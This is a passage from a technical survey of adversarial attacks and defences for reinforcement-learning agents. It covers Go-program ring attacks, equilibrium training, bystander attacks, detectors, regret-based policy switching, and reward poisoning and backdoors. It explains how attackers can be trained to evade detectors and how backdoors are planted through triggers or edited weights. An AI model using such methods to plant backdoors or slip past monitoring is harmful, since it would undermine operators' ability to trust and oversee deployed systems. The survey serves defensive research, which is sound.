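| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
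| | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Iterated training | Attacker from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | First separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| | Second separate attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original ring attack | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| | Fine-tuned ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row gives 10%, while Wang and colleagues gave 14%, because Tseng and colleagues have a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The percentages for the transformer are large because its training was short and the attacker's total compute includes the original attack. Fine-tuning the attacker took less compute than training the transformer.

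None of the defences withstood the new attackers. All but one of these attackers used some form of the ring attack, so the victims had learned to defend against particular rings but not against rings in general. The exception, the "gift" attack, gets KataGo to give up two stones in a position where an obscure rule against repeating a board position stops it from recapturing. According to KataGo's developer, the same shape is harmless in most games, and the network's estimates don't change when that rule does. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring attack.

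The defences did make attacks harder. The first separate attacker beat the iterated victim easily at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4% of games, whereas the original attack had won 97% against an undefended program. The final victim also lost some normal strength, since the undefended network from which training began won 66% of its games against it. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victim to resist them.

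These win rates are not a reliable way to rank the victims. At 65,536 visits, the May 2024 network lost more often than the December 2023 network, even though it had trained on more attack positions. This is probably because it faced a better attacker.

Tseng and colleagues also set a standard that doesn't depend on the attacker's compute. A program is "human-robust" if no opponent can make it lose through a blunder that a competent human would avoid. All the victims fail this test, because an amateur can almost always see and avoid the losing moves.

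They argue that if robustness can't be achieved in Go, which is adversarial by nature and gives the attacker only a limited set of legal moves, it will be harder to achieve in messier tasks. This assumes that Go programs are typical, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these programs may be unusually vulnerable.

Progress since then has been partial. Tseng and colleagues cite *ResTNet*, a 2024 design that combines convolutional and transformer layers, as more robust to a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. KataGo now supports transformers, but the results above suggest that changing the architecture won't solve the problem alone. Attacks that need less compute might help more, because developers could then train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations that expose an agent's mistakes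 instead of training an attacker. Training against stronger attackers may also help. Guo, Wu and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021) that retraining agents against the stronger adversaries they had developed made the agents more resistant.

### Training for an equilibrium

A different approach is to look for a policy that has no damaging best response. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, start from the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. If $V$ is the first player's expected return in a zero-sum game, the equilibrium pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ satisfies

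$$V(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \le V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \le V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2)$$

for every alternative $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The right-hand inequality is the guarantee for the first player: no opponent, however it trained, can push the return below the equilibrium value.

The win rate that an equilibrium policy guarantees can be low. In the game You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's policy for the first player won 24% of games against its policy for the second. If the two policies formed an exact equilibrium, 24% would be the first player's guaranteed win rate. Guo and colleagues say they can't promise any particular rate.

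PATROL trains several candidate policies for each player, two in the main experiments. In every round:

1. The program finds the strongest opponent for each candidate among the other player's candidates.
2. PPO updates the candidate against that opponent.
3. The program updates its estimate of $V$ from new games.

After the last round, the candidates play each other, and the strongest candidate for each player becomes that player's final policy. RARL also trains two players in a zero-sum game, but its adversary applies forces to a robot and has no task of its own.

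Guo and colleagues show that simply alternating between retraining the victim and the attacker can fail to converge even in simple games. They claim that PATROL converges to an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as it gathers more games. The theorem assumes a limited learning rate and a smooth, differentiable estimate of $V$. It covers two-player zero-sum games with simultaneous moves, so it doesn't apply to Go, where players take turns.

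The informal argument for convergence is incomplete because it shows only that an update brings the two players' values closer together against the opponents chosen in that round. The next round may use different opponents, against which the difference could grow again. With only two candidates per player, the strongest available opponent may also be far from a true best response.

One of the paper's own test games shows why this matters. The first player picks $x$ to minimise a function and the second picks $y$ to maximise it:

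$$f(x,y) = x^3 - 9x^2 - 2x^3y^2, \qquad -50 \le x, y \le 50$$

The paper gives $(6, 0)$, where $f = -108$, as the equilibrium and reports that PATROL finds it. But if the second player stays at $y = 0$, the first can lower $f$ to $-147{,}500$ by moving to $x = -50$, so $(6, 0)$ is only a local equilibrium on this range. The printed range may be a mistake, since another game in the same table has a range that excludes its own equilibrium. If the range is correct, PATROL stopped at a point that a player could easily improve on, and the guarantee against arbitrary opponents fails in that game.

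The experiments are more encouraging. Guo and colleagues attacked PATROL's policies in six games, including the four robot games. They used Gleave and colleagues' method and a stronger one that also rewards the attacker for changing the victim's actions. Both attacks generally won less often against PATROL than against agents trained by self-play, though the difference was small in sumo between four-legged robots. On average, no attacker did better than the opponent that PATROL had trained alongside the victim. This result is expected near an equilibrium, but the attackers in the robot games trained for about 30 million steps, a much smaller effort than the one that beat KataGo.

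Other methods aim for policies that are hard to exploit. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a growing pool of policies and train each new one against a mixture of them. In rock-paper-scissors, once the pool contains all three moves, the equilibrium mixture plays each move equally often. Variants of another method, counterfactual regret minimisation, have beaten professional poker players. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest such methods for Go, but neither group tested them.

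### Attacks by neutral third parties

PATROL's guarantee concerns an opponent in a two-player game, but a car on a public road also encounters drivers who aren't competing with it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained such bystanders to make other agents fail in battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator.

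The attacker doesn't know the victim's reward, so it can't use the negative of that reward as its own. Peng and colleagues instead reward the bystanders for events that lead to failure, such as damage to the victim or delay in its task. The bystanders observe only part of the scene, so a memory network estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome. They train the network on whole episodes so that its estimates for the steps add up to a final score that depends on whether the victim failed.

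Without a defence, the attack reduced the victims' success rate from 100% to 12% on a motorway and from 72% to 28% at a junction. In four StarCraft battles, their success rate fell from at least 95% to 10% or less. Peng and colleagues then tried three defences: retraining against the bystanders, PATROL, and CAMP, a noise-based method designed for attacks that manipulate the environment.

| Task | Defence | Success without attack | Success under attack |
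|---|---|---|---|
| Larger StarCraft battle | None | 95% | 0% |
| | Retraining | 35% | 80% |
| One-soldier StarCraft battle | None | 100% | 4% |
| | CAMP | 100% | 6% |
| | PATROL | 98% | 82% |
| | PATROL, against retrained attackers | 98% | 38% |
| Road junction | None | 72% | 28% |
| | CAMP | 82% | 44% |

The retrained agents did far better with the attackers present than without them. They had apparently learned to rely on the bystanders' behaviour, much as the retrained runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker.

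CAMP had almost no effect in the StarCraft battle. Peng and colleagues conclude that it can't affect attacks of this kind, but at the junction it raised success under attack by 16 percentage points. Success without an attack also rose, by 10 points, so part of the gain may come from better driving.

PATROL worked well until Peng and colleagues changed the number of bystanders and retrained them. Its success rate then dropped to 38%, still well above the 4% without a defence, although the two attacks used different numbers of bystanders. PATROL's theorem doesn't cover third parties, so this result doesn't contradict it. But a developer who relied on the theorem's guarantee would need to know that nobody else could enter the game, which is impossible to ensure on a public road.

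### Can a detector recognise an adversarial policy?

The detectors in the previous section mostly look for signs that someone has altered an observation, but in this attack the observations are real. Peng and colleagues argue that existing detectors therefore don't apply to their attack, though they didn't test any. Their argument may not hold for detectors that monitor the agent's behaviour. AD3, for example, tracks how often one action follows another, and a runner that keeps falling over probably produces an unusual pattern.

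A detector could look for unusual activity inside the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues recorded this activity during games against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to it. Under this model, activity during games against the adversary was less likely than activity against any other opponent they tested, including one that moved at random. They used this result to explain the attack and didn't set a detection threshold or measure false alarms. In humanoid sumo, activity against two unfamiliar but normal opponents was as unusual as activity against the random one, so a detector based on this signal might often mistake a new opponent for an attacker.

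Wang and colleagues found a few channels in one layer of KataGo's network whose activity differed sharply between positions with a ring and almost identical positions without one. A monitor on those channels might recognise the ring attack, but there is no reason to expect it to detect the "gift" attack. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning is a poor warning sign, because it often drops sharply only when the ring is already lost.

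The hidden-opponent test suggests one way to respond to an alarm: the runner could stop using its observations of the blocker. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of adversaries at the start of a game and wrongly flags 5% of normal blockers. From the win rates above, the runner would then beat the adversary in

$$0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 14\% \approx 90\%$$

of games, and its win rate against normal blockers would fall only from 53% to about 51%. Gleave and colleagues didn't test such a switch, and real alarms would come later in the game.

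Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, point out that earlier attack models did not account for how easily a defender might detect the attack. The first adversaries' reward did not penalise conspicuous behaviour such as lying on the ground. A detector that catches them may therefore do much worse against an attacker that is also rewarded for staying unnoticed.

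## Can an agent cope with an attacker that changes strategy during deployment?

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker chooses a strategy before deployment and keeps to it. A real attacker might stop, start again or change strategy, and on many days there might be no attack. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to expect attacks weaker than the worst case. Well-protected sensors may limit how often and how strongly an attacker can interfere, and the strongest attack is hard to find with limited computing power.

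### Why one fixed policy can fall short

Suppose a car has four policies to choose from, with these average returns on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Policy | No attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hesitant | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Worst-case training would select the cautious policy, because its lowest return is the highest of the four. If nobody attacks, that policy returns 0.40 less per trip than the best alternative. If an attacker is active on 40% of trips, the balanced policy averages 0.69, the fast one 0.64 and the cautious one 0.60. The best choice therefore depends on how often attacks happen, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

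A policy tuned to one attack can make errors when that attack changes or stops. If an attacker always shifts a car's GPS reading two metres to the left, the car can learn to shift it two metres back to the right. If the attacker then switches to shifting the reading two metres to the right, the correction doubles the error to four metres. If the attack stops, the correction causes an error of two metres.

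*SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, reports failures in a simulated computer network after the attacker changed strategy. Defenders trained against one strategy did worse against unfamiliar or mixed strategies. A defender trained against a mixture did better in both cases, but a developer still has to guess which strategies to include.

### PROTECTED

Liu, Deng and colleagues' method, PROTECTED, deploys a small set of policies and lets the agent change between them from one episode to the next. Its aim is low regret, which is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best single policy would have earned against the same attackers:

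$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[J(\pi, \nu_t) - J(\pi_t, \nu_t)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_t$ and $\nu_t$ are the agent's and the attacker's policies in episode $t$, and $J$ is the expected return. Exploitability, by contrast, depends only on the strongest attacker.

If $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, no algorithm can guarantee low regret within a reasonable number of episodes. Liu, Deng and colleagues prove this with an attacker that makes every state look the same. Suppose the car has to turn correctly at 20 junctions and receives a reward only at the end. Its readings carry no information, so it has to search blindly among $2^{20}$ routes, or about a million. The proof needs an attacker that can make very different states look alike. A small attack budget might prevent this, but the paper leaves the question open.

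PROTECTED therefore restricts the choice to a small set of policies. A new policy is dominated, and so not worth adding, if some random mixture of the existing policies does at least as well against every attacker. In the table above, choosing the fast and cautious policies with equal probability gives 0.80 without an attack and 0.35 under one, which dominates the hesitant policy, but no mixture of the two dominates the balanced policy.

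The training program builds the set one policy at a time:

1. Train a first policy.
2. Start a new policy and a new attacker, and find the existing policy that does best against that attacker.
3. Update the attacker, using SA-RL or PA-AD, to increase the new policy's lead over that existing policy.
4. Update the new policy with PPO to raise its return against the attacker.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the same pair until training ends, then add the policy to the set and start on the next.

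This attacker searches for conditions in which the existing policies do badly and the new one does well, whereas ATLA's attacker only minimises the agent's return. The main experiments use five policies, and training takes about twice as long as it does for PA-ATLA or WocaR-RL.

During deployment, choosing a policy is a bandit problem: the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only the reward of the one it picked. PROTECTED uses a standard algorithm called EXP3. All five policies start with a probability of 1/5. In each episode the agent draws a policy at random, follows it to the end and records the return $R$. It then adds $R/\omega$ to that policy's running total, where $\omega$ is the probability with which it drew the policy. The next probabilities are

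$$\omega_{t+1}(\pi) = \frac{e^{\eta\, \hat{R}_t(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{\eta\, \hat{R}_t(\pi')}}$$

where $\hat{R}_t(\pi)$ is the running total and $\eta$ the learning rate. Dividing by $\omega$ makes up for policies that the agent seldom tries. If a policy with a return of 0.6 has a probability of 0.2, it adds 3 to its total in a fifth of episodes, which averages 0.6.

The random draw is essential because, for any deterministic rule, some sequence of losses causes a regret of at least half the number of rounds, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) show in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*.

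### What the regret bound guarantees

For $K$ policies, $T$ episodes and returns between 0 and 1, EXP3's expected regret is at most

$$\sqrt{2TK \ln K} = \sqrt{2 \times 1000 \times 5 \times 1.609} \approx 127$$

with five policies and 1,000 episodes. The agent therefore earns on average at most 0.127 less per episode than the best of its five policies. Over 10,000 episodes the limit falls to 0.04, and bringing it down to 0.01 takes about 161,000. These figures assume that the developer knows $T$ when setting the learning rate. Otherwise the limit for 1,000 episodes is 179.

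The attacks may change in any way, as long as the attacker doesn't react to the agent. But the comparison is with the best single policy, not the best sequence of them. Suppose an attacker leaves the car alone for 500 trips and then attacks on the next 400. The fast policy earns $500 + 40 = 540$, and the cautious policy also earns 540. A car that switched from fast to cautious when the attacks began would earn 740.

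EXP3 may switch to the cautious policy much too late. After 500 quiet trips, the fast policy's running total is about 200 higher than the cautious policy's. The cautious policy closes the gap by 0.5 per attacked trip, so it needs about 400 attacked trips to catch up. The car could have almost no regret and still drive badly for most of the attack.

Some bandit algorithms have regret guarantees against the best sequence of policies with at most $S$ switches. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a bound of order $\sqrt{TKS \ln(TK/S)}$ for an algorithm called Exp3.P. With $S = 10$ switches, $K = 5$ policies and $T = 1{,}000$ episodes, this is 557 before any constant factor, so the bound becomes useful only over much longer deployments.

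The figure of 127 is also an average over the agent's random draws. For Exp3.P, the regret limit that holds with 95% probability is 781 out of 1,000, which is too high to guarantee much.

If the right response to an attack isn't in the set, the agent loses more than the bandit bound allows for. Liu, Deng and colleagues prove that a finite set with no such loss always exists, but it may have to be enormous. In one of their examples, an agent with fewer than $2^H$ policies, where $H$ is the number of steps, loses at least 0.25 against some attacker. Rewards in that example can reach 1 per step, so this loss is small over a long episode.

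### PROTECTED on simulated robots

Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return across four attacks: random noise, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. The figures are for the median of 21 training runs.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
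| WocaR-RL | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |
| PROTECTED | 3,652 / 2,526 | 6,319 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

PA-AD sharply reduces the returns of the ATLA agents. On Ant, the worst return that Zhang and colleagues had found for ATLA with memory and a penalty was 3,765, and PA-AD lowers it to 220. PROTECTED has the highest return in every column except SA-RL on HalfCheetah, where WocaR-RL gets 5,365 and PROTECTED gets 5,089.

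On Walker2d, PROTECTED's return is about 50% higher than the other methods' even without an attack, so part of its advantage there comes from better walking. A second table in the paper gives its median returns under PA-AD as 4,239 on Walker2d and 4,273 on Ant, instead of 5,803 and 4,312. The lower figures and their standard deviations are identical to those for WocaR-RL's best runs in the same table, which suggests a copying error.

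Most of the improvement seems to come from the policies in the set rather than from choosing among them online. When Liu, Deng and colleagues let EXP3 choose among the ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL agents, the return on Ant under PA-AD was 3,246, barely above the 3,164 for WocaR-RL alone. Training several policies also gives the developer several chances to find a good one. WocaR-RL's best run on Ant reached 4,273, close to PROTECTED's median. Liu, Deng and colleagues explain that the other methods can achieve such results but often get stuck at worse solutions. Three policies did almost as well as five on Ant (4,303 against 4,312).

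EXP3 took up to 800 episodes to find the best policy against an attacker that never changed. If each episode were a car trip, 800 episodes at two trips a day would take more than a year. The agent also needs to know its true return after each episode, which an attacker who controls its observations might prevent.

Liu, Deng and colleagues tested switching only on Ant. The attacker alternated between PA-AD and no attack, either with a period of 100 to 1,000 episodes or by choosing at random every 50 episodes. PROTECTED's average return stayed above those of PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL, and the probabilities it assigned to its policies shifted when the attacker switched. However, PROTECTED already beats both methods on Ant with and without PA-AD, so it could have won this test with little adaptation. A comparison with the best single policy from its own set would have measured how much adapting contributed.

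The paper also describes how to attack PROTECTED when the set of policies is known, by training an attacker to minimise the return of whichever policy does best against it. This attacker adapts to the defence before deployment but doesn't react to the agent's choices afterwards.

### Attackers that react to the agent

If the attacker reacts, low regret can be meaningless. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain why. Let $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ be the agent's loss in round $t$, which may depend on all its choices so far. Ordinary regret compares the agent's loss with $f_t(X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}, y)$, where the $X$s are its actual choices and $y$ is the alternative. This is the loss if the attacker had reacted to the agent's real history while the agent somehow played $y$ all along. Policy regret instead accounts for how the attacker would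 have reacted to $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t)\right] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y, \dots, y)$$

Suppose an attacker watches the car's first trip. If the car uses the fast policy, the attacker makes it fail on every later trip, whatever policy it uses. Otherwise, the attacker leaves it alone. Ordinary regret is zero because no change of policy on a later trip would have helped. But if the car picks its first policy at random from five, it fails on about 200 of 1,000 trips on average, and always using one of the other four policies would have avoided these failures. Arora and colleagues prove that for every learning algorithm, some attacker of this kind causes policy regret proportional to $T$.

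They also describe an attack on EXP3 itself. An attacker that can repeat the algorithm's calculations sets the loss from each policy equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 then drifts towards choosing all five policies equally often and loses about 0.2 per episode, whereas the average loss from sticking to any one policy would approach zero. PROTECTED uses EXP3, but Liu, Deng and colleagues did not test it against this attack.

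Learning is possible if the attacker has a short memory. The agent keeps each policy for several episodes before updating, so that the attacker's reaction settles and the agent can measure the reward from staying with that policy. For bandits, Arora and colleagues show that policy regret then grows only as $T^{2/3}$. With five policies and an attacker that remembers one previous choice, their theorem and the EXP3 bound together limit policy regret to about 480 over 1,000 episodes, or 0.48 per episode. Over 100,000 episodes, the limit per episode falls to about 0.10.

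### Limits on learning against a changing opponent

Similar limits apply in Markov games, MDPs in which several players' actions jointly determine the rewards and the next state. In the table, $T$ is the number of episodes and $H$ is the number of steps in each. A Markov policy depends only on the current state.

| Source | What the agent knows or assumes | Comparison | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
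| Tian and colleagues | Can't observe the opponent's actions | Best fixed policy | At least of order $\min(\sqrt{2^H T},\, T)$ in some games |
| Tian and colleagues | Same | Minimax value | Order $T^{2/3}$ is achievable |
| Liu, Wang and Jin | Observes the opponent's actions | Best fixed Markov policy | At least of order $\min(T, 2^H)/H$ in some games |
| Liu, Wang and Jin | Learns the opponent's policy after each episode | Best fixed Markov policy | Order $\sqrt{T}$ is achievable |
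| Nguyen-Tang and Arora | Opponent may remember everything | Policy regret | Proportional to $T$ in some games |
| Nguyen-Tang and Arora | Opponent has a short memory and a fixed, consistent way of reacting | Policy regret | Order $\sqrt{T}$ is achievable |

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove their negative result with a game that works like a combination lock. The agent earns a high reward only if all $H$ of its actions are right, and the opponent scrambles the states so that the agent can't tell along the way whether an action was correct. With $H = 20$, the agent may need on the order of a million episodes. It can do much better if it aims only for the minimax value, the return it can secure against the strongest opponent.

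However, the minimax value can be a low target. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays rock for the first 500 games and paper for the next 500. Over the 1,000 games, equilibrium play earns zero on average, always playing paper earns 500, and switching from paper to scissors halfway through earns 1,000.

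The problem can remain difficult even when the agent observes the opponent's actions. In the hard game of Liu, Wang and Jin, the opponent picks one of only $H$ Markov policies at random in each episode, and the agent must respond without knowing which one. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the agent needs far fewer episodes, but the computation can still be intractable, even when the agent knows the rules and every policy the opponent might use.

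Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, measure policy regret. An opponent with a short memory can still be hard to learn against, because its way of reacting may change from one episode to the next. Even if its way of reacting stays fixed, the agent may have to test a huge number of policies separately. The paper therefore also assumes that the opponent is consistent, meaning that it reacts similarly to similar policies, so the agent can generalise from those it has tried. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies the problem when players observe only part of the state, again for opponents with a short memory and a fixed way of reacting.

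The negative results concern specially constructed games, and many real tasks may be easier. But a developer can't assume that an attacker will have a short memory or react consistently, because the attacker has a strong incentive to avoid both.

### Attacks linked across time

An attacker can also change what it does within an episode. The usual budget lets it shift the car's GPS reading two metres left at one step and two metres right at the next. Many real disturbances, such as wind, change more gradually. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second limit. If $p_t = \hat{s}_t - s_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

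$$\|p_t\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar{\varepsilon}$$

They usually set $\bar{\varepsilon}$ to $\varepsilon/5$. With $\varepsilon = 2$ metres, the GPS error can then change by at most 0.4 metres per step, so moving from two metres left to two metres right takes ten steps.

The extra limit only removes options, so it can't make the strongest possible attack stronger. But it can help a learned attacker find a damaging strategy, such as a steady push in one direction, because the attacker has fewer strategies to search. WocaR-RL's returns rose when Liang and colleagues loosened the limit beyond a certain point. Since the looser limit still allowed every earlier attack, the attacker must have missed attacks stronger than the one it found.

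Their defence, GRAD, is adversarial training based on PSRO, and it keeps one pool of agents and another of attackers. In each round it calculates the equilibrium mixture of each pool, trains a new agent against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the agents' mixture, and adds both to their pools. Liang and colleagues prove that this converges to an approximate equilibrium when the numbers of steps and actions are finite. The robots in their experiments have continuous actions, so the proof doesn't cover them.

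Under time-linked attacks on observations, GRAD's average return across five robots was 45% higher than the strongest competitor's. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot with a large observation, its lead under attacks on actions was 17% without the extra limit and 40% with it. A further test applied the limit to the average of the last ten perturbations:

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
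|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR-RL | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better competitor ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid and averages 19%. Longer training may explain part of this lead. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the easier robots (about 20 hours on one graphics processor) and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid (about 40 hours), while the ATLA methods trained for 2 million and 10 million steps.

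GRAD's training prepares the agent for attackers whose perturbations vary within an episode, but the agent doesn't keep learning from attacks once it is deployed.

### When both sides keep learning

Researchers have published very few tests in which an agent and its attacker both learn after deployment. Most recent studies still finish training before the test begins. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026) trained agents against an attacker that the researchers controlled, then measured the return with and without an attacker. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker can collect data while it attacks, but its target is an already trained policy.

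Work on computer networks comes closer to testing an attacker that changes strategy during deployment. Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other in a simulated network, but this was joint training, not deployment. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) let an attacker keep learning while the defences changed, though the defender itself did not learn. When the defender patched the routes that the attacker used most, the errors in the attacker's value estimates rose six- to eightfold, yet its reward stayed largely stable. A defence that works at first may therefore lose its effect as the attacker learns.

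Defenders can also switch between policies, as PROTECTED and the supervisor of Havens and colleagues do. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) cites two earlier systems that use a behaviour tree, a structured set of decision rules, to switch between learned defences when the attacker's behaviour changes.

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) simulates a deployment in which, at every step, the defender adjusts how it divides a fixed budget among possible attacks and the attacker then picks its best response. But the defender doesn't control an agent through a sequence of states, and the attacker calculates its response exactly instead of learning it from experience.

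## What protects an agent whose training has been corrupted?

Most of the defences described so far assume that the agent learned from uncorrupted data. An attacker who can corrupt that data doesn't need access to the agent's sensors later, because the agent will follow a bad policy even when its readings are accurate. In reward poisoning, the attacker falsifies only the rewards, for example by giving the car a high reward for swerving. Data poisoning is broader and includes altered transitions and invented trips. An agent with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular sticker on a road sign.

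These attackers can learn too. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats poisoning a learning agent as its own MDP and uses deep reinforcement learning to find efficient attacks.

### Why robustness to false observations doesn't carry over

Training against false observations makes an agent's behaviour stable, but not necessarily good. If the car has learned from poisoned rewards to swerve at a junction, the SA regulariser makes it swerve there more reliably. ATLA has the same weakness, because its agent still maximises whatever reward it receives.

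A backdoor's trigger can also lie far outside the attack budget. A nine-pixel patch in the corner of an Atari screen covers little of the image but can change those pixels completely. *BACKDOORL* (2021) describes a backdoor that needs no false observation, because its trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent. In that attack the developer is the attacker and can train the agent in any way, so a defence that changes the training would never run. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) shows that attackers can also add a backdoor to a finished policy by editing its weights.

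### Regret and the amount of corruption

One robust-learning approach tolerates some corrupt training episodes and limits the damage they can do. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that learns over $T$ episodes. In $C$ of them, an attacker chooses the rewards and transitions. The agent doesn't know $C$ or which episodes are corrupt.

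When an attacker corrupts training can matter more than how often. If the attacker makes the best road look terrible on the car's first few trips, an ordinary exploring agent may avoid that road for a very long time. Lykouris and colleagues therefore run several learners in parallel, each built to tolerate a different amount of corruption. The less tolerant learners learn quickly, and the more tolerant ones correct the mistakes these fast learners make.

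Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also run learners with different assumptions about $C$, but they choose among them more efficiently. For tasks with small tables of states and actions, their regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T} + C$$

The first term is the regret from exploring an unknown environment, which arises even without an attack. Its average per episode shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The second term is the regret caused by the corruption. Wei and colleagues calculate $C$ by adding up how far the attacker changes the rewards and transitions in each episode, so a slight change counts for less than a drastic one. They measure regret against the best policy for the uncorrupted environment.

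The table shows the progress for a million episodes. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

| Source | Order of regret | $C = 100$ | $C = 2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | $(1+C)\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 111,000 | No useful limit |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) | $\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 11,000 | No useful limit |
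| Wei and colleagues | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 1,100 | 3,000 |

Corruption multiplies the regret from exploration in the first bound but only adds to it in the last, and no algorithm can improve on this additive dependence in general. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) extends the result to attackers who choose the losses freely in every episode, with a bound that worsens only when transitions are corrupted. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) obtains a bound of the same form for tasks with too many states to list in a table.

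An attacker that never stops defeats all of these bounds. If it controls a single step in every episode, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the regret. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, study this case. They assume that the attacker controls transitions at the same $\Lambda$ steps of every episode, as it might if it had taken over one router in a network. When those steps are consecutive and the agent knows which they are, the regret is of order

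$$H\sqrt{T\,(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, this is about 4% of the largest possible loss for one vulnerable step and 25% for two. For three it exceeds 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. An agent that doesn't know which steps are vulnerable can still learn, but its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$.

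The attacker in Wei and colleagues' analysis must commit to its corruption before it sees the agent's current choice. An attacker that sees the choice first can do more damage to algorithms such as EXP3, which divide each reward by the probability of the action. If the agent picks an action 1% of the time, corrupting that action's reward by 1 once shifts the estimate by 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (October 2026) gave an algorithm whose regret against such an attacker is of order $d\sqrt{T} + dC$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe an action. The algorithm is for bandits, which have no sequence of states, and the agent must know $C$.

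Few of these algorithms are ready for use on a robot. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) notes that papers on the subject usually include neither a practical implementation nor experiments.

### Working back to the true rewards

The regret bounds allow for any kind of corruption, but limit the amount. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, do the reverse. Their attacker can change every reward, but the defender knows what the attacker is trying to do. It wants the agent to adopt a target policy $\pi_\dagger$, and it changes the rewards as little as possible to achieve this:

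$$\min_{R} \|R - \bar{R}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^{\pi_\dagger} \ge \rho^{\pi} + \varepsilon_\dagger \ \text{for every other deterministic policy } \pi$$

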